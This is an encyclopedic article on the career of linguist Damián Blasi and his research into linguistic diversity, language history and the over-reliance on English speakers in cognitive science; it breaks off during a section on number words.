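# Damián E. Blasi: career and research on linguistic diversity, cognition and language models

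## Blasi's training, posts and collaborators

Damián Ezequiel Blasi is an Argentine researcher who studies why the world's languages differ and what effects those differences have. He trained as a physicist, earned a doctorate in computer science, and has been a research professor at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona since November 2023. Most of his work is in linguistic typology, which compares languages by structural features such as word order, sounds or case marking (the endings or particles that show who does what to whom). On the Culture, Cognition, and Coevolution Lab's *Dr. Damian Blasi* page, he describes his method as mainly statistical. His material includes grammars of endangered languages, historical accounts of peoples, ancient human remains and very large collections of text.

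In nearly all of his research, Blasi asks whether a feature found in most of the world's languages is common because human minds favour it, or because the people who happened to have it spread across a continent for reasons unrelated to grammar. In *Précis of Linguistic Diversity Through Data*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, Blasi (2020) gives examples of the second explanation. He argues that the domestication of the sweet potato in the Pacific, the tameness of the llama in the Andes, and the custom of marrying outside one's group in Australia each helped make particular language structures common in those regions.

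The difficulty comes from language families, which are groups of languages descended from a common ancestor. Spanish, Russian and Hindi, for example, all belong to the Indo-European family. Related languages inherit features from their common ancestor, so a hundred of them are not a hundred independent observations. Linguists have identified more than 300 families, but a handful contain most of the world's languages.

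According to the précis, cognitive scientists tended to read a common feature as a sign of what humans prefer and a rare one as a sign of something awkward or unstable, while historical linguists and anthropologists mostly assumed that language change is neutral and used the same features to trace migrations. Neither group read much of the other's work. Blasi set out to test the cognitive scientists' hypotheses against the pattern expected if languages simply inherited features regardless of their content. He has since come to attribute a large share of the structural differences between languages to history. In FABBS's 2026 profile, *Language as a Living History*, he says that general design principles explain "only a modest fraction" of these differences.

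Psychologists draw most of their participants from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies, which matters for Blasi's later work. He has only recently begun to study large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

### From philosophy to physics

Blasi started university in 2004 as a philosophy student in Buenos Aires. He describes this period in *113. Damian Blasi*, an interview with Benjamin James Kuper-Smith, host of the BJKS Podcast. He came from a low-income household in a city four hours from the capital. Argentina was in one of its periodic crises, and within a year he had run out of money. He could either go home or apply for a full fellowship to study physics in Patagonia.

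Money was the main reason, though he had another. An older professor used to end every philosophy lecture, whether on ethics or on Descartes, with some appeal to physics. Blasi got the impression that physics was where philosophical claims went for their authority, and thought he might as well learn it at the source. (He now says the impression was mistaken.)

His curriculum vitae, published by ICREA as *Damián Ezequiel Blasi*, gives the following dates. Argentina's National Commission of Nuclear Energy funded his fellowship from August 2007, so some time evidently passed between the money running out and the fellowship starting. He finished the *licenciatura*, a five-year first degree, in 2009 and a master's in interdisciplinary and statistical physics in 2010, both through the Instituto Balseiro in Bariloche. Switching subjects did little to change his interests. He told Kuper-Smith that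 he was applying methods from physics to language as soon as he could do his own research. He told FABBS that what fascinated him was "not graphene or bosons, but language and human societies."

Blasi then held two short research posts. From April to August 2011 he worked in Trieste, Italy, in a laboratory that studied how infants acquire language. He saw how much effort experiments with babies take and concluded that he was not an experimentalist. From November 2011 to May 2012 he was at the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai, where he tried to determine whether the Indus script records a language, using methods from physics. The script consists of sequences of repeated symbols from some of the earliest cities in South Asia, and scholars still disagree about what they are. Blasi remembers the time as productive but says it was "not exactly what I wanted to do".

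He has no degree in linguistics. His degrees are in physics and computer science, and he learned linguistics on the job, beginning in Leipzig.

### Leipzig and the Max Planck institutes

Blasi did his doctoral research in Leipzig, Germany, from July 2012 to September 2015. He was formally based at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences and divided his time between it and the linguistics department of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology. From February to July 2014 he was a visitor at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands. He did not defend his thesis until March 2018, which is why some sources give that year for the doctorate.

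He held the later affiliations alongside jobs elsewhere. From 2016 to 2021 he was affiliated with the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History in Jena, which listed him as an affiliate of its Department of Linguistic and Cultural Evolution. For 2022–2023, the CV on ICREA's site lists him in a department of the same name at an institute for "Evolutionary Biology". This is almost certainly a slip for Evolutionary Anthropology, because the link beside the entry leads to the institute of that name in Leipzig.

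His time in Leipzig changed how he works. By his own account, he arrived with a physicist's confidence about other people's fields and looked for the fewest parameters that could explain a phenomenon. In the linguistics department's journal clubs, colleagues would spend two hours on whether a language of New Guinea had vowel harmony (a rule that makes the vowels within a word resemble one another), or whether a marker was a dative, the form that typically marks a recipient. "At first I was bored to death," he told the BJKS Podcast. After reading more grammars and talking more with the people who wrote them, he decided that the details he had been leaving out were important and that nearly all his intuitions about language had been wrong. He also thought other scientists undervalued comparative linguists' trove of systematic observations of human behaviour.

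Blasi still values the constant movement between model and observation in physics, and its practice of imagining a system at extremes, such as infinite or zero temperature, to see what a theory implies. He says he dropped the bias towards elegance. In the physics he had learned, curves fitted the data neatly and the noise was well behaved. Human history is, in his words, "a terrible experiment", since some conditions occur repeatedly, others almost never occur, and nobody can rerun it. In the précis, he calls building statistical models that did justice to expert knowledge "by far the most demanding" task of his doctoral years.

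Blasi publishes with many other people, partly because he relies on specialists for deep knowledge of particular languages. He grew up speaking only Spanish, claims no gift for languages, and is annoyed when strangers who hear what he does ask how many he speaks. He usually works from features that linguists have already recorded, and brings in someone who has worked on the languages themselves when a study needs it. He admits that his thesis topics depended partly on which databases existed and which experts were willing to collaborate. Findings that the press attributes to Blasi are therefore nearly always the work of a group, and he is not always the first author.

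From September 2015 to August 2019 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Zürich, working in both the Department of Comparative Linguistics and the Psycholinguistics Laboratory. He went there to deepen his knowledge of linguistics, and was soon teaching courses on first language acquisition, meaning and the biology of language. His recurring co-authors from this time on include the comparative linguist Balthasar Bickel, the computational linguist Ryan Cotterell and Russell Gray, who studies cultural evolution. He wrote eight papers with Cotterell from 2019 to 2021 alone, and at least five journal articles with Gray from 2022 to 2024. His joint papers cover a wide range of topics, some of them unusual, such as panpipes and whether dogs that smell their owner expect to see that person.

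### Harvard and the WEIRD problem

Blasi moved to the United States in September 2019 as a fellow of Harvard's Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study, which gives people from very different fields a year to work on their own projects. According to Harvard Magazine's *Radcliffe Institute Announces 2019-2020 Fellows* (2019), the institute admitted 3.7 percent of applicants that year, and its 55 fellows included writers, artists, historians and scientists. Blasi remembers reading widely that year and talking to people far outside his field.

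In August 2020 he joined Joseph Henrich's laboratory in Harvard's Department of Human Evolutionary Biology, where he was a postdoctoral researcher until September 2023. For most of that time he was also a fellow of the Harvard Data Science Initiative.

Henrich's group, the Culture, Cognition, and Coevolution Lab, studies how culture evolves. It starts with how individuals learn from one another, and in particular how natural selection may have shaped whom and what people choose to copy. It then uses mathematical models to show how many such acts of learning add up to institutions, ethnic groups or social classes. The group also runs experiments and fieldwork in a range of societies to investigate how these products of culture alter the way people reason and what they want. Finally, it studies how culture may have affected human genes. If people have cooked meat for long enough, the practice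 may have changed the human gut, and the group suspects that long-lived cooperative institutions changed human social instincts in a similar way.

It is easy to see why Henrich's group appealed to Blasi. In his doctorate, he had tried to separate the mind's influence on language from history's. The group studies the possibility that history has also shaped the mind, which would make the two influences harder to separate.

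The WEIRD concept also came from Henrich, years before he or Blasi arrived at Harvard. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan were all at the University of British Columbia when they wrote *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010). They complained that behavioural scientists published broad claims about human beings while testing a very narrow selection of them. They reviewed comparative studies of visual perception, fairness, cooperation, spatial reasoning, moral judgement and several other subjects. Results varied substantially between populations, and WEIRD participants were frequently at the far end of the range. They concluded that WEIRD people were among the least representative for generalising about the species.

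The researchers who coined the acronym WEIRD meant it as a reminder to other researchers. They warned against dividing the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD halves, since societies outside the label may have very little in common. Blasi later applied the argument to language in an article with Henrich, the language researcher Asifa Majid and two others, in which they objected to cognitive science's reliance on English speakers.

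### Barcelona

Blasi holds his present post through ICREA, the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies. ICREA is a foundation with no campus of its own, set up in 2001 with the support of the Catalan government, that hires researchers and places them in existing universities and institutes. According to ICREA's *Who we are*, it has more than 300 researchers in 48 host institutions. It selects them through an annual competition judged by panels of experts. The contract is permanent, equivalent to tenure, and doesn't require teaching, although Blasi taught a course on evolutionary approaches to humans and language in his first full year. Outside committees review each professor after three years and every five years after that.

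ICREA's rules for its 2025 call also forbid holding a permanent post outside the Catalan system, even part-time. Blasi keeps a looser link with Harvard as a research associate of Henrich's group, and the Culture, Cognition, and Coevolution Lab's *Current Lab Members* page still lists him under his ICREA title. That is presumably why some press coverage in 2026 places him at Harvard, although his employer is in Barcelona.

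In his first-person ICREA profile, Blasi lists three interests: what the world's languages share and where they differ; how they changed over the Holocene, roughly the past 12,000 years; and what their diversity means in practice for science, technology, education and medicine. He has recently added AI, particularly LLMs.

### Prizes and public work

Blasi won the Glushko Dissertation Prize in 2020 for a thesis dated 2018. The prize goes to doctoral theses that matter to more than one of the fields making up cognitive science. An older biography from CARTA, a centre in San Diego for research on human origins, dates the award to 2019, but the official list in the Cognitive Science Society's *Glushko Dissertation Prize* includes him among the 2020 winners, and his CV agrees.

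In the same year he became a Branco Weiss Fellow, with a project on the effects of dominant languages, which he now calls behemoth languages because they have so many speakers and resources that they crowd out others. The project came from a concern that medical therapies, school assessments and software developed in English are then used with speakers of languages that work quite differently. According to the Branco Weiss Fellowship's *Damián Blasi*, he planned to measure that mismatch with large databases of scientific publications and patents, and then build models to estimate how well a resource designed and tested in one language will work in another. Much of his later work on language technology comes from the same concern.

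Blasi received his largest award in September 2025, when Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, named him one of eight Schmidt Polymaths. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Eight Scientists named 2025 Schmidt Polymaths to tackle breakthroughs in new disciplines* (2025), each will receive up to $2.5 million over five years, on condition that they try something new to them. Blasi plans to study how people in different cultures solve problems and how the diversity of languages affects the large AI models on which other software is built.

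In 2026 he received the Early Career Impact Award from FABBS, a federation of scientific societies in the behavioural and brain sciences. The award honours researchers in their first ten years after the doctorate. One of that year's awards was reserved for a member of the Cognitive Science Society, according to the society's notice, *FABBS Early Career Impact Award*. Blasi gave a keynote at the society's annual conference in Rio de Janeiro and discussed his work at length with the podcast host Cooperrider (2026) in *The natural history of linguistic diversity*.

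Since 2022 he has also advised UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, as a member of the expert committee for its World Atlas of Languages. The committee helps estimate how many languages people use today and gathers information on how they use them. In a 2024 essay for the anthropology magazine *SAPIENS*, Blasi wrote that even some linguists consider a full count "ultimately unobtainable".

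## What databases and historical models show about the world's languages

Blasi's data on language features come from grammars, dictionaries and word lists, many based on years of fieldwork. Coders use these sources to answer fixed questions about each language, such as whether the verb comes before its object or whether the language has tone (the use of pitch to distinguish words). Once thousands of languages are in one table, researchers can look for features that tend to occur together.

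### How one large family can create a false pattern

Suppose a researcher has 100 languages and wants to know whether those that put the verb before the object also tend to have tone. Eighty belong to one family and inherited both features from an ancestor that happened to have them. The other 20 each come from a different family, with five languages in each of the four possible combinations. Tone then appears in 85 of the 90 languages with the verb before the object (94 percent) and in five of the remaining ten, a pattern that could be mistaken for a law of grammar. If the researcher counts each family once, the figures are 6 out of 11 and 5 out of 10, which is almost no difference.

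Real language families are about as uneven in size. Blasi lists Indo-European, Austronesian, Atlantic-Congo, Sino-Tibetan and one centred on New Guinea as the dominant families. Age doesn't explain the difference in size. The Mayan languages and the Malayo-Polynesian branch of Austronesian both began to diverge around 4,500 years ago, but by one count there are now 31 Mayan languages and 1,235 Malayo-Polynesian ones.

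Counting each language family once is a crude fix because it discards most of the data and ignores borrowing between neighbouring languages. Borrowing also produces irregular geographic patterns. Languages along a main river may share features that become less common up its tributaries, or a cluster of similar languages may mark the extent of an empire that left little archaeological evidence.

Blasi uses statistics to check whether a pattern recurs in separate language families and regions, and whether it lasts longer within families than inheritance alone would predict. He also looks for agreement between kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. For example, skeletal evidence isn't affected by the accidents in a language family's history that can distort a database of grammars.

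### Words for "nose" and the grammar of creoles

In a 2016 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Blasi and four co-authors tested the long-standing textbook claim that the link between a word's sound and its meaning is arbitrary. They used lists of basic vocabulary from about two thirds of the world's languages and set their statistical thresholds to avoid false positives. The linguists who compiled the lists had also picked words they thought free of sound symbolism. Both factors made links between sound and meaning harder to detect, so any the study found would be a lower bound.

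Words for "nose" tend to contain nasal consonants such as *n*, words for "tongue" tend to contain *l* or *r*, and words for "small" tend to contain the vowel in "see". By Blasi's later summary, 40 percent of the associations tested held across most families and areas, though the article itself refers more vaguely to a considerable proportion of the basic vocabulary. The associations didn't last unusually long within families or spread unusually well between neighbours, so he concluded that languages keep producing them afresh. Because these patterns seem to arise repeatedly, they are much better evidence that people's minds or mouths play a role than the pattern in the small example above, which came from a single ancestor.

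These are only tendencies. *The sound of swearing*, a study of profanity across languages, cites the same research as finding that *m* is unusually rare in words for "skin", but notes that some languages use it there anyway. *Sound-meaning associations allow listeners to infer the meaning of foreign language words* (Hayakawa and Marian, 2023) adds some experimental support. People who spoke only English heard 45 pairs of opposites in nine foreign languages and matched words to meanings better than chance in every language, as did Spanish speakers in a follow-up. Both groups spoke European languages, though, so the experiment covers far less of the world than the word lists do.

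Blasi also studied creoles, which were a harder case. A creole arises within a few generations where people with no common language have to communicate, for instance on plantations that relied on enslaved labour. Many cognitive scientists have treated creoles as a natural experiment. They argue that speakers first used a simplified pidgin and that a full grammar then developed from it. Since this grammar would inherit almost nothing from earlier languages, it would show what the mind itself contributes.

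In a 2017 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Blasi, Susanne Michaelis and Martin Haspelmath compared 48 creoles with 111 other languages. They could tell the two groups apart statistically, but traced most creole features to the parent languages. Word order usually came from the language that had supplied most of the vocabulary, often a European one. The way verbs mark their participants was more closely linked to the other languages the creole's first speakers brought with them. Western European and West African languages are heavily over-represented among the parents, so creoles resemble one another largely because of shared ancestry.

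John McWhorter and Peter Bakker are among the linguists who regard creoles as a distinct type. McWhorter argues that adults learning a language in a hurry drop much of its complexity, such as inflectional endings, and that a list of parent languages can't explain this loss. Blasi and his co-authors also found a creole profile, so the dispute is about its cause. Blasi writes that the results "leave no room" for a massive loss and reinvention of structure, which seems too strong. The data show that the coded features mostly come from the parent languages, but they can't rule out losses in parts of the grammar that nobody coded.

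### Soft food and the sound f

Speakers pronounce *f* and *v* by putting the lower lip against the upper teeth, which is easier when the upper teeth sit slightly in front of the lower ones. Young people everywhere tend to have this overbite, but a diet of tough food wears the teeth until the two rows meet edge to edge. The linguist Charles Hockett suggested in 1985 that softer food had therefore made *f* and *v* more common.

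Blasi, Steven Moran and four colleagues took up the idea in *Science* in 2019, and their study is the best example of his preference for several kinds of evidence. Skeletons showed that the overbite lasted into adulthood more often once people processed their food. In a computer model of the face, *f* and *v* took about 29 percent less muscular effort with an overbite than with an edge-to-edge bite. Hunter-gatherers' languages had about a quarter as many of these sounds as the languages of food producers. A reconstruction of the Indo-European family suggested that the sounds became common there only in the last few thousand years.

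The anthropologist C. Loring Brace had objected to Hockett that the adult overbite was far too recent in Europe to explain the spread of *f*. The 2019 team responded by pointing to Bronze Age skulls that already have an overbite. The comparison of hunter-gatherers with farmers has a different problem, which is that the languages are not all independent cases. Many hunter-gatherer languages are Australian, and most Australian languages lack *f*, *s* and nearly all similar sounds, so teeth may not be the reason. The muscle model avoids that objection, but it simulates a face, not a speech community. The effect is also only probabilistic. Korean speakers, for example, have farmed for millennia, but their language has neither *f* nor *v*.

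In his thesis, Blasi had already looked for effects of the environment on speech. He reported that complex tone systems are less common in dry regions, and that languages in densely vegetated areas have comparatively few stops (consonants such as *p* and *k* that block the air completely). These results are weaker because they are based on geographical distributions, without supporting evidence like the skulls and the muscle model.

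### Grambank and the effect of ancestry

The early studies used the databases available at the time. Grambank is much larger, covering 195 grammatical features in 2,430 languages, with more than 400,000 data points. Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity*, published in *Science Advances*. Blasi was the third of the paper's many authors.

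Skirgård and colleagues found that a language's grammar reflects its family more than its neighbours. They also estimated that if today's endangered languages fell out of use, some regions would lose far more of their grammatical variety than others.

Grambank can only include languages that somebody has described, and many descriptions have gaps. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (2025) used Grambank to test 191 proposed universals of grammar, so the number of usable languages ranged from 329 to 2,226, depending on the universal. About a third of the proposals still had statistical support after controlling for ancestry and location. Most of these concerned word order or hierarchies, in which one feature tends to appear only where another already does.

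### How many languages there used to be

All these databases have a more basic limit because they contain almost no languages that disappeared before someone could write them down. In a July 2026 paper in *Science*, Blasi, the anthropologist Marcus Hamilton, Russell Gray and the Yale linguist Claire Bowern tried to estimate how many such languages there had been.

*Roughly 7,500 languages exist worldwide today, with half now endangered* (Dolan, 2026) describes three rival accounts that scholars had proposed of how the number of languages changed during the Holocene. In the first, which extrapolates from very diverse places such as New Guinea and Vanuatu, there were 12,000 or far more languages before farming, and the number has fallen ever since. In the second, the number started at 6,000 to 10,000, grew with agriculture, and began to shrink when large states appeared about 4,000 years ago.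 In the third, the number stayed roughly level until European colonial expansion.

Nobody can check these estimates against records, because writing is only about 6,000 years old and early scribes recorded few languages. The team instead began with 171 societies of foragers and fishers whose way of life had changed little through contact with farmers. The median group had about 800 people. Food supply and walking distance seem to limit how large such a group can grow while its members stay in regular contact.

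The next step is division. Estimates put the world's population 12,000 years ago at 4.4 to 7 million. If 5.5 million people lived in groups of 1,000, and each group had its own language, there were 5,500 languages. The team's statistical version of this sum allows for a spread of group sizes and for the uneven regional coverage of the data. According to the Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026), its results centred on 4,500 to 6,200 languages, within a wider range of 3,300 to 7,800. (A median of 800 would give a higher figure, but a few very large groups pull the average above the median.)

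The team started with two ratios, about one language for every thousand people 12,000 years ago and about one for every million today, when there are 7,500 languages for eight billion people. The researchers then simulated thousands of paths along which the number of languages per person could have fallen between those two points. They multiplied each path by an existing reconstruction of world population at 1,000-year intervals to get the number of languages over time. Three basic shapes accounted for more than 96 percent of the variation among the resulting curves.

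Most of the curves rise for most of the Holocene, peak between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, long before Columbus, and then drop steeply. Science News' *The golden age of language was a few thousand years ago* puts the peak at 20,000 to 75,000 languages. A Reuters report on KSL's site, *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages*, puts it at 30,000 to more than 75,000. Both ranges are very wide, but even the lowest estimate is well over twice today's total.

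### What the estimate depends on

The starting figure assumes that each group had its own language. Johanna Nichols, a linguist at Berkeley who was not involved in the study, doubts this. She told Cottier (2026), in *Humanity's 'golden age' of language may have occurred 2,000 years ago*, that the speech of many small neighbouring communities may have formed "just a big continuum" of dialects, which would make separate languages hard to count. If each language typically covered two groups, the estimate for 12,000 years ago would fall from 5,500 to 2,750.

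The peak depends more on another assumption, that the number of languages grew more slowly than the number of people. In an interview for Science Friday's *Researchers identify a 'golden age' of language diversity* (2026), Blasi defended this assumption by arguing that the technologies that let populations grow also let more people live under one authority. The general trend is hard to dispute, given the ratio of people to languages at the start and at the end, but the peak depends on when most of the change happened.

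A rough calculation, not the team's own, shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed pattern of change. Many estimates put the world's population 2,000 years ago at around 200 million. If the number of languages per person fell in a straight line from one per thousand to one per million, there would have been about one language per 6,000 people by then, or some 33,000 languages, well within the published range. If instead the average number of speakers per language grew by the same percentage every century, a typical language would already have had more than 300,000 speakers, and the world would have had about 600 languages.

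The second path must be wrong, because New Guinea alone has around a thousand languages today, many of them much too different to have separated in the past 2,000 years. But the range between 600 and 33,000 is wide, and the model has no data from the middle of the period to narrow it. The tall, late peak therefore depends heavily on which paths the researchers considered plausible. Nichols's objection matters less, since halving the starting figure on the straight-line path still leaves about 17,000 languages at the time of the early Roman Empire.

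Other research suggests that languages could have multiplied fast enough. Hamilton and Walker (2019), in *Nonlinear diversification rates of linguistic phylogenies over the Holocene*, estimated that the number of languages in a family doubled about every 700 years over the past 6,000 years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 2,300 years. However, they measured only families that still exist, so they probably overestimated the average growth rate.

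Pacheco Coelho, Haynie and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic shifts, inter-group contact, and environmental conditions drive language extinction and diversification*, lend some support to the idea of a limit on group size. They found that when a population reaches such a limit, it splits, and so does its language. They also found that a shrinking population can break into separate groups and so produce new languages. A model that multiplies population by a steadily falling ratio cannot account for this, because in that model the number of languages falls whenever the population does.

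Lyle Campbell, a linguist at the University of Hawaii, told Cottier that the work "may even be on the right track" but called it "highly speculative". Bowern acknowledged to ScienceAlert, for *A Forgotten Wave of Extinction May Have Erased Thousands of Human Languages* (2026), that the model has many gaps. It leaves out local factors, such as when each region took up farming, and large-scale replacements of one population by another. She defends the result on the grounds that many variants of the model gave a similar trajectory. That is reassuring about the details the team varied, but less so about the assumptions all the variants shared.

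### Empires as suspects

The model dates the decline in the number of languages but does not include empires, so the researchers infer the cause from the timing. In their paper, quoted in the Smithsonian magazine article *Three Millennia Ago, Humans May Have Spoken Thousands More Languages*, they link the decline to the period when "multinational empires first spread along with their languages, pathogens and cultures". Bowern adds that the historical record, though patchy, contains cases of regional languages replacing local ones.

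On Science Friday, Blasi pointed to the Iron Age in the Old World, when the plough, iron weapons and domesticated horses made some groups far more powerful than their neighbours. He said languages could have disappeared because the expanding groups killed their speakers or attracted them to a new identity, or because farmers pushed foragers onto poorer land, where they died out or had to join other groups. The model can't be used to determine which of these happened. An Iron Age explanation also can't cover the whole world, since the Americas and Australia had no iron-using empires before Europeans arrived.

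If the total fell to 7,500 over 2,000 years, the world lost an average of 6 to 34 more languages a year than it gained, depending on how high the peak was. About four languages a year now fall out of use. Blasi told Science Friday that two of the best predictors of endangerment today are formal schooling and paved roads. Schools bring in a national language, and roads take people to cities where they need it.

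The behemoth languages are at the other end of this process. 404 Media's *Scientists Uncover Lost 'Golden Age' of Languages That Ended 1,000 Years Ago* lists English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi as examples. According to Dolan, nearly five billion people now use at least one of the ten most common languages. Size brings further advantages, including schools, publishing and, more recently, software, so a behemoth can continue to displace smaller languages without conquest.

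### Common because its speakers spread

Blasi thinks the 2026 study matters most for theories of the mind. If most languages vanished within the past few thousand years, and the survivors were largely those of expanding populations, then the most common features of today's languages may have spread with those populations by chance. He told ScienceAlert that even the feature that most languages share today "might be a consequence of this bottleneck", in which case it would not show what people's minds prefer. His doctoral thesis made the same argument, but the 2026 study bases it on a much larger number of missing languages.

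The argument from population expansion is strong against inferring preferences from raw frequencies, but weaker against patterns that recur in families with no known connection. Populations expanded because of crops, animals and armies. If grammar played no part, a feature that spread with one population should be common in its language family and neighbouring languages, but not everywhere. The 2025 test of proposed universals controlled for this kind of spread and found that languages in separate lineages tend to change towards the same preferred patterns. Blasi's own results on the words for "nose" and "tongue" also support shared preferences. Population history can explain some features and shared preferences others.

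Statistical controls cannot recover a linguistic feature that disappeared along with everyone who used it. In *An inverse correlation between structural linguistic and human genetic diversity*, Graff and several co-authors (2026) found that structural diversity in languages tends to be high where genetic diversity is low, and attributed these hotspots to relative isolation. Such places are probably the best remaining guide to what languages looked like before the big expansions, but they are a small part of the world. Blasi suspects that the full range of linguistic structures was wider than linguists have recorded. He told Cottier that the finding hints at "a potentially much richer and more exotic phenotype of language."

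## The case against studying the mind mainly through English speakers

Most of what psychologists know about human thinking comes from speakers of one language, English. In *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science* (2022), Blasi, Henrich and colleagues argue that this has led the field to mistake habits of English speakers for features of the human mind. Their article, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, is a review of existing experiments.

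The argument has three premises: English is unusual in several respects, a person's language affects some kinds of nonlinguistic thinking, and researchers still present findings from English speakers as findings about humans in general. According to the review, for example, journals expect researchers who studied speakers of, say, Turkish to name the language in the title or abstract, but don't expect this of those who studied English speakers.

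English is unusual in some ways. Fewer than a third of languages allow three consonants before a vowel, as in "street", and English spelling is so irregular that its readers have higher rates of diagnosed dyslexia, other things being equal. In other ways English is ordinary. Like most languages, it lacks tone, and Blasi told the BJKS Podcast that he doesn't consider English extreme in how directly people speak. But the case against relying on English speakers doesn't depend on English being unusual, because if languages differ in ways that affect thought, even an average language would be a poor substitute for the rest.

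Blasi's four co-authors came from different fields. Joseph Henrich had already made a similar argument about societies, known as the WEIRD argument. Evangelia Adamou, a linguist at the French research agency CNRS, studies bilingual speakers, whom psychologists long treated as exceptions to a single-language norm. The review cites studies in which people who often mix languages in conversation lose no time switching between them, provided the test resembles the way they normally talk.

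David Kemmerer of Purdue University studies how the brain represents meaning. Many neuroscientists think the brain represents the meaning of a word like "kick" partly with the systems it uses for seeing and moving. Kemmerer argues that if they are right, and word meanings differ between languages, those systems must work somewhat differently in speakers of different languages, even when nobody is talking. According to the review, hardly anyone has tested this directly.

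Asifa Majid, a psychologist at Oxford, contributed research on the senses. Psychologists had assumed that people everywhere find sights easiest to put into words, followed by sounds, textures, tastes and finally smells. Majid and her colleagues measured how closely speakers of each of 20 languages agreed on names for what they perceived. They found 13 different rankings of the senses, and only the English ranking matched the expected order better than chance.

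### Naming smells

English and Dutch speakers usually describe a smell by its source, such as lemon. Jahai, the language of a hunter-gatherer community on the Malay Peninsula, has about a dozen words for smells themselves. One covers the stinging smells of petrol, smoke and certain insects, and another covers bloody, fishy and meaty smells.

Majid, Burenhult and colleagues (2018), in *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures*, asked 30 Jahai speakers and 30 Dutch speakers to name 37 single-molecule odours with no obvious source. The Jahai speakers took about two seconds to answer and gave 22 different answers in total, while the Dutch speakers took about 13 seconds and gave 707.

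The researchers also filmed the participants' faces, and in the first two seconds both groups tended to show similar signs of pleasure or disgust at the same odours. The study is therefore strong evidence that languages differ in how they treat smell, but it gives little reason to think that vocabulary changes how a smell first feels.

Vocabulary may matter more for what people associate with a smell. *Odor–color associations differ with verbal descriptors for odors*, a comparison of Thai, Dutch and Maniq speakers, found few odour–colour matches that held across all three languages. Thai and Dutch speakers agreed on yellow for banana, but anyone who silently names the smell "banana" is likely to choose yellow, so the word may have an effect only because people use it during the task.

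The Jahai and Dutch participants also differed in much besides language. Seventeen of the Jahai speakers had never been to school, while all the Dutch speakers had at least a high school education. Way of life seems to matter too. *Inter- and Intra-Species Communication of Emotion* describes other work by Majid's group, in which the Semaq Beri, mobile hunter-gatherers, named smells more easily than a more settled community on the same peninsula.

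### Saying thank you

Some psychologists have linked gratitude to better relationships, health and sleep, and often assume that people have to express it to benefit. In *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018) checked how often people express gratitude. They filmed speakers of eight languages in their homes and communities, and looked for moments when someone asked for something and got it.

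The person who had asked expressed appreciation in only 51 of these 928 cases (5.5 percent), although the team counted nods and remarks such as "sweet". English speakers, recorded in Britain, did so 14.5 percent of the time, Italian speakers 13.5 percent, and speakers of the other six languages combined 2 percent. Speakers of Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador with no conventional way to say "thank you", never did so in 97 cases.

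People usually complied with requests in all eight languages, so everyday cooperation doesn't seem to depend on spoken thanks. Blasi suggests that people may return the favour later, as close friends do. This is a good example of researchers generalising from English, but it is weak evidence about whether language affects thought. Floyd and colleagues warn against confusing the feeling of gratitude with its expression. The difference also looks more like custom than grammar or ancestry, since Polish and Russian belong to the same language family as English and Italian but had rates of only 2 to 3 percent.

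### Verbs for mistaken beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In a typical version, a man leaves his keys on a table and goes out, and someone else moves them to a desk. A child who expects him to look on the table when he returns understands that he holds a false belief. According to textbooks, children can do this from about age four.

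Some languages have a compact way of marking false beliefs. In many varieties of Spanish, *cree que* means that someone believes something, while the reflexive *se cree que* can imply that the belief is false. Blasi told the BJKS Podcast that children get a labelled example of a false belief each time they hear the reflexive form, and may therefore grasp the idea sooner. The host objected that German speakers have to spell out that the belief is untrue, which ought to be clearer. Blasi replied that a short, frequent expression is probably easier for a small child than a long description.

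*The influence of language and socioeconomic status on children's understanding*, by Shatz, Diesendruck and colleagues, compared preschoolers who spoke Turkish or Puerto Rican Spanish, which have explicit terms for false belief, with preschoolers who spoke English or Brazilian Portuguese, which lack them. The children's language affected their answers when the experimenters asked what a character would *think*, but not when they asked where the character would *look*. The terms may therefore have helped children understand the question more than they helped them understand other minds.

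Blasi and his co-authors also cite experiments that trained children on sentences like "she thought that…", and research on newly emerging sign languages. They conclude that language at least supports this ability, though they accept that psychologists still dispute how. Blasi would like researchers to record many families, count how often each child hears verbs like "thought", and control for other differences between households, but he doesn't think they have the means to do so yet.

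### Planning a sentence

Blasi has worked on an experiment testing whether grammar directs attention. Basque adds a special ending, the ergative, to the noun for someone who acts on something, such as the gardener in "the gardener planted trees". German uses the same form for the gardener in that sentence and in "the gardener crouched". In a 2022 paper in *Brain and Language*, Aitor Egurtzegi, Blasi and their colleagues recorded the eye movements and electrical brain activity of Basque and Swiss German speakers as they described pictures. The two groups differed on both measures early in planning. The researchers inferred that the ergative makes speakers commit to a sentence structure sooner, whereas an unmarked noun lets them decide later.

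These participants were preparing to speak, so their grammar almost certainly mattered. Some psychologists hold that language usually only directs attention during a task, without changing the underlying concepts. In a 2008 experiment, Anna Papafragou, Justin Hulbert and John Trueswell showed English and Greek speakers short animations of movement. The groups looked at different things when they had to describe the scenes, but at much the same things when they were watching only to remember them.

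Blasi and colleagues cite a later comparison of English and Greek speakers, which used scenes of one thing making another move, such as a girl kicking a ball into a goal. Within half a second, English speakers looked more at the kick than Greek speakers did, even when the task was only to look in silence. The evidence on gaze is therefore mixed, and people may describe a scene to themselves without being asked.

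The 2022 review applies a similar argument to language models. Researchers had found that models good at predicting the next word also predicted reading times and brain activity well, and some suggested that brains and models work in similar ways. Blasi and his co-authors reply that English, with its rigid word order, may encourage prediction more than languages that rely on word endings, so the resemblance may not hold for speakers of those languages.

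### Number words

Number is the review's strongest example of language affecting more than attention. Blasi and his co-authors accept that people can think about things their language has no word for, but they argue that in a few domains, people without the words have only a vague idea, or none.

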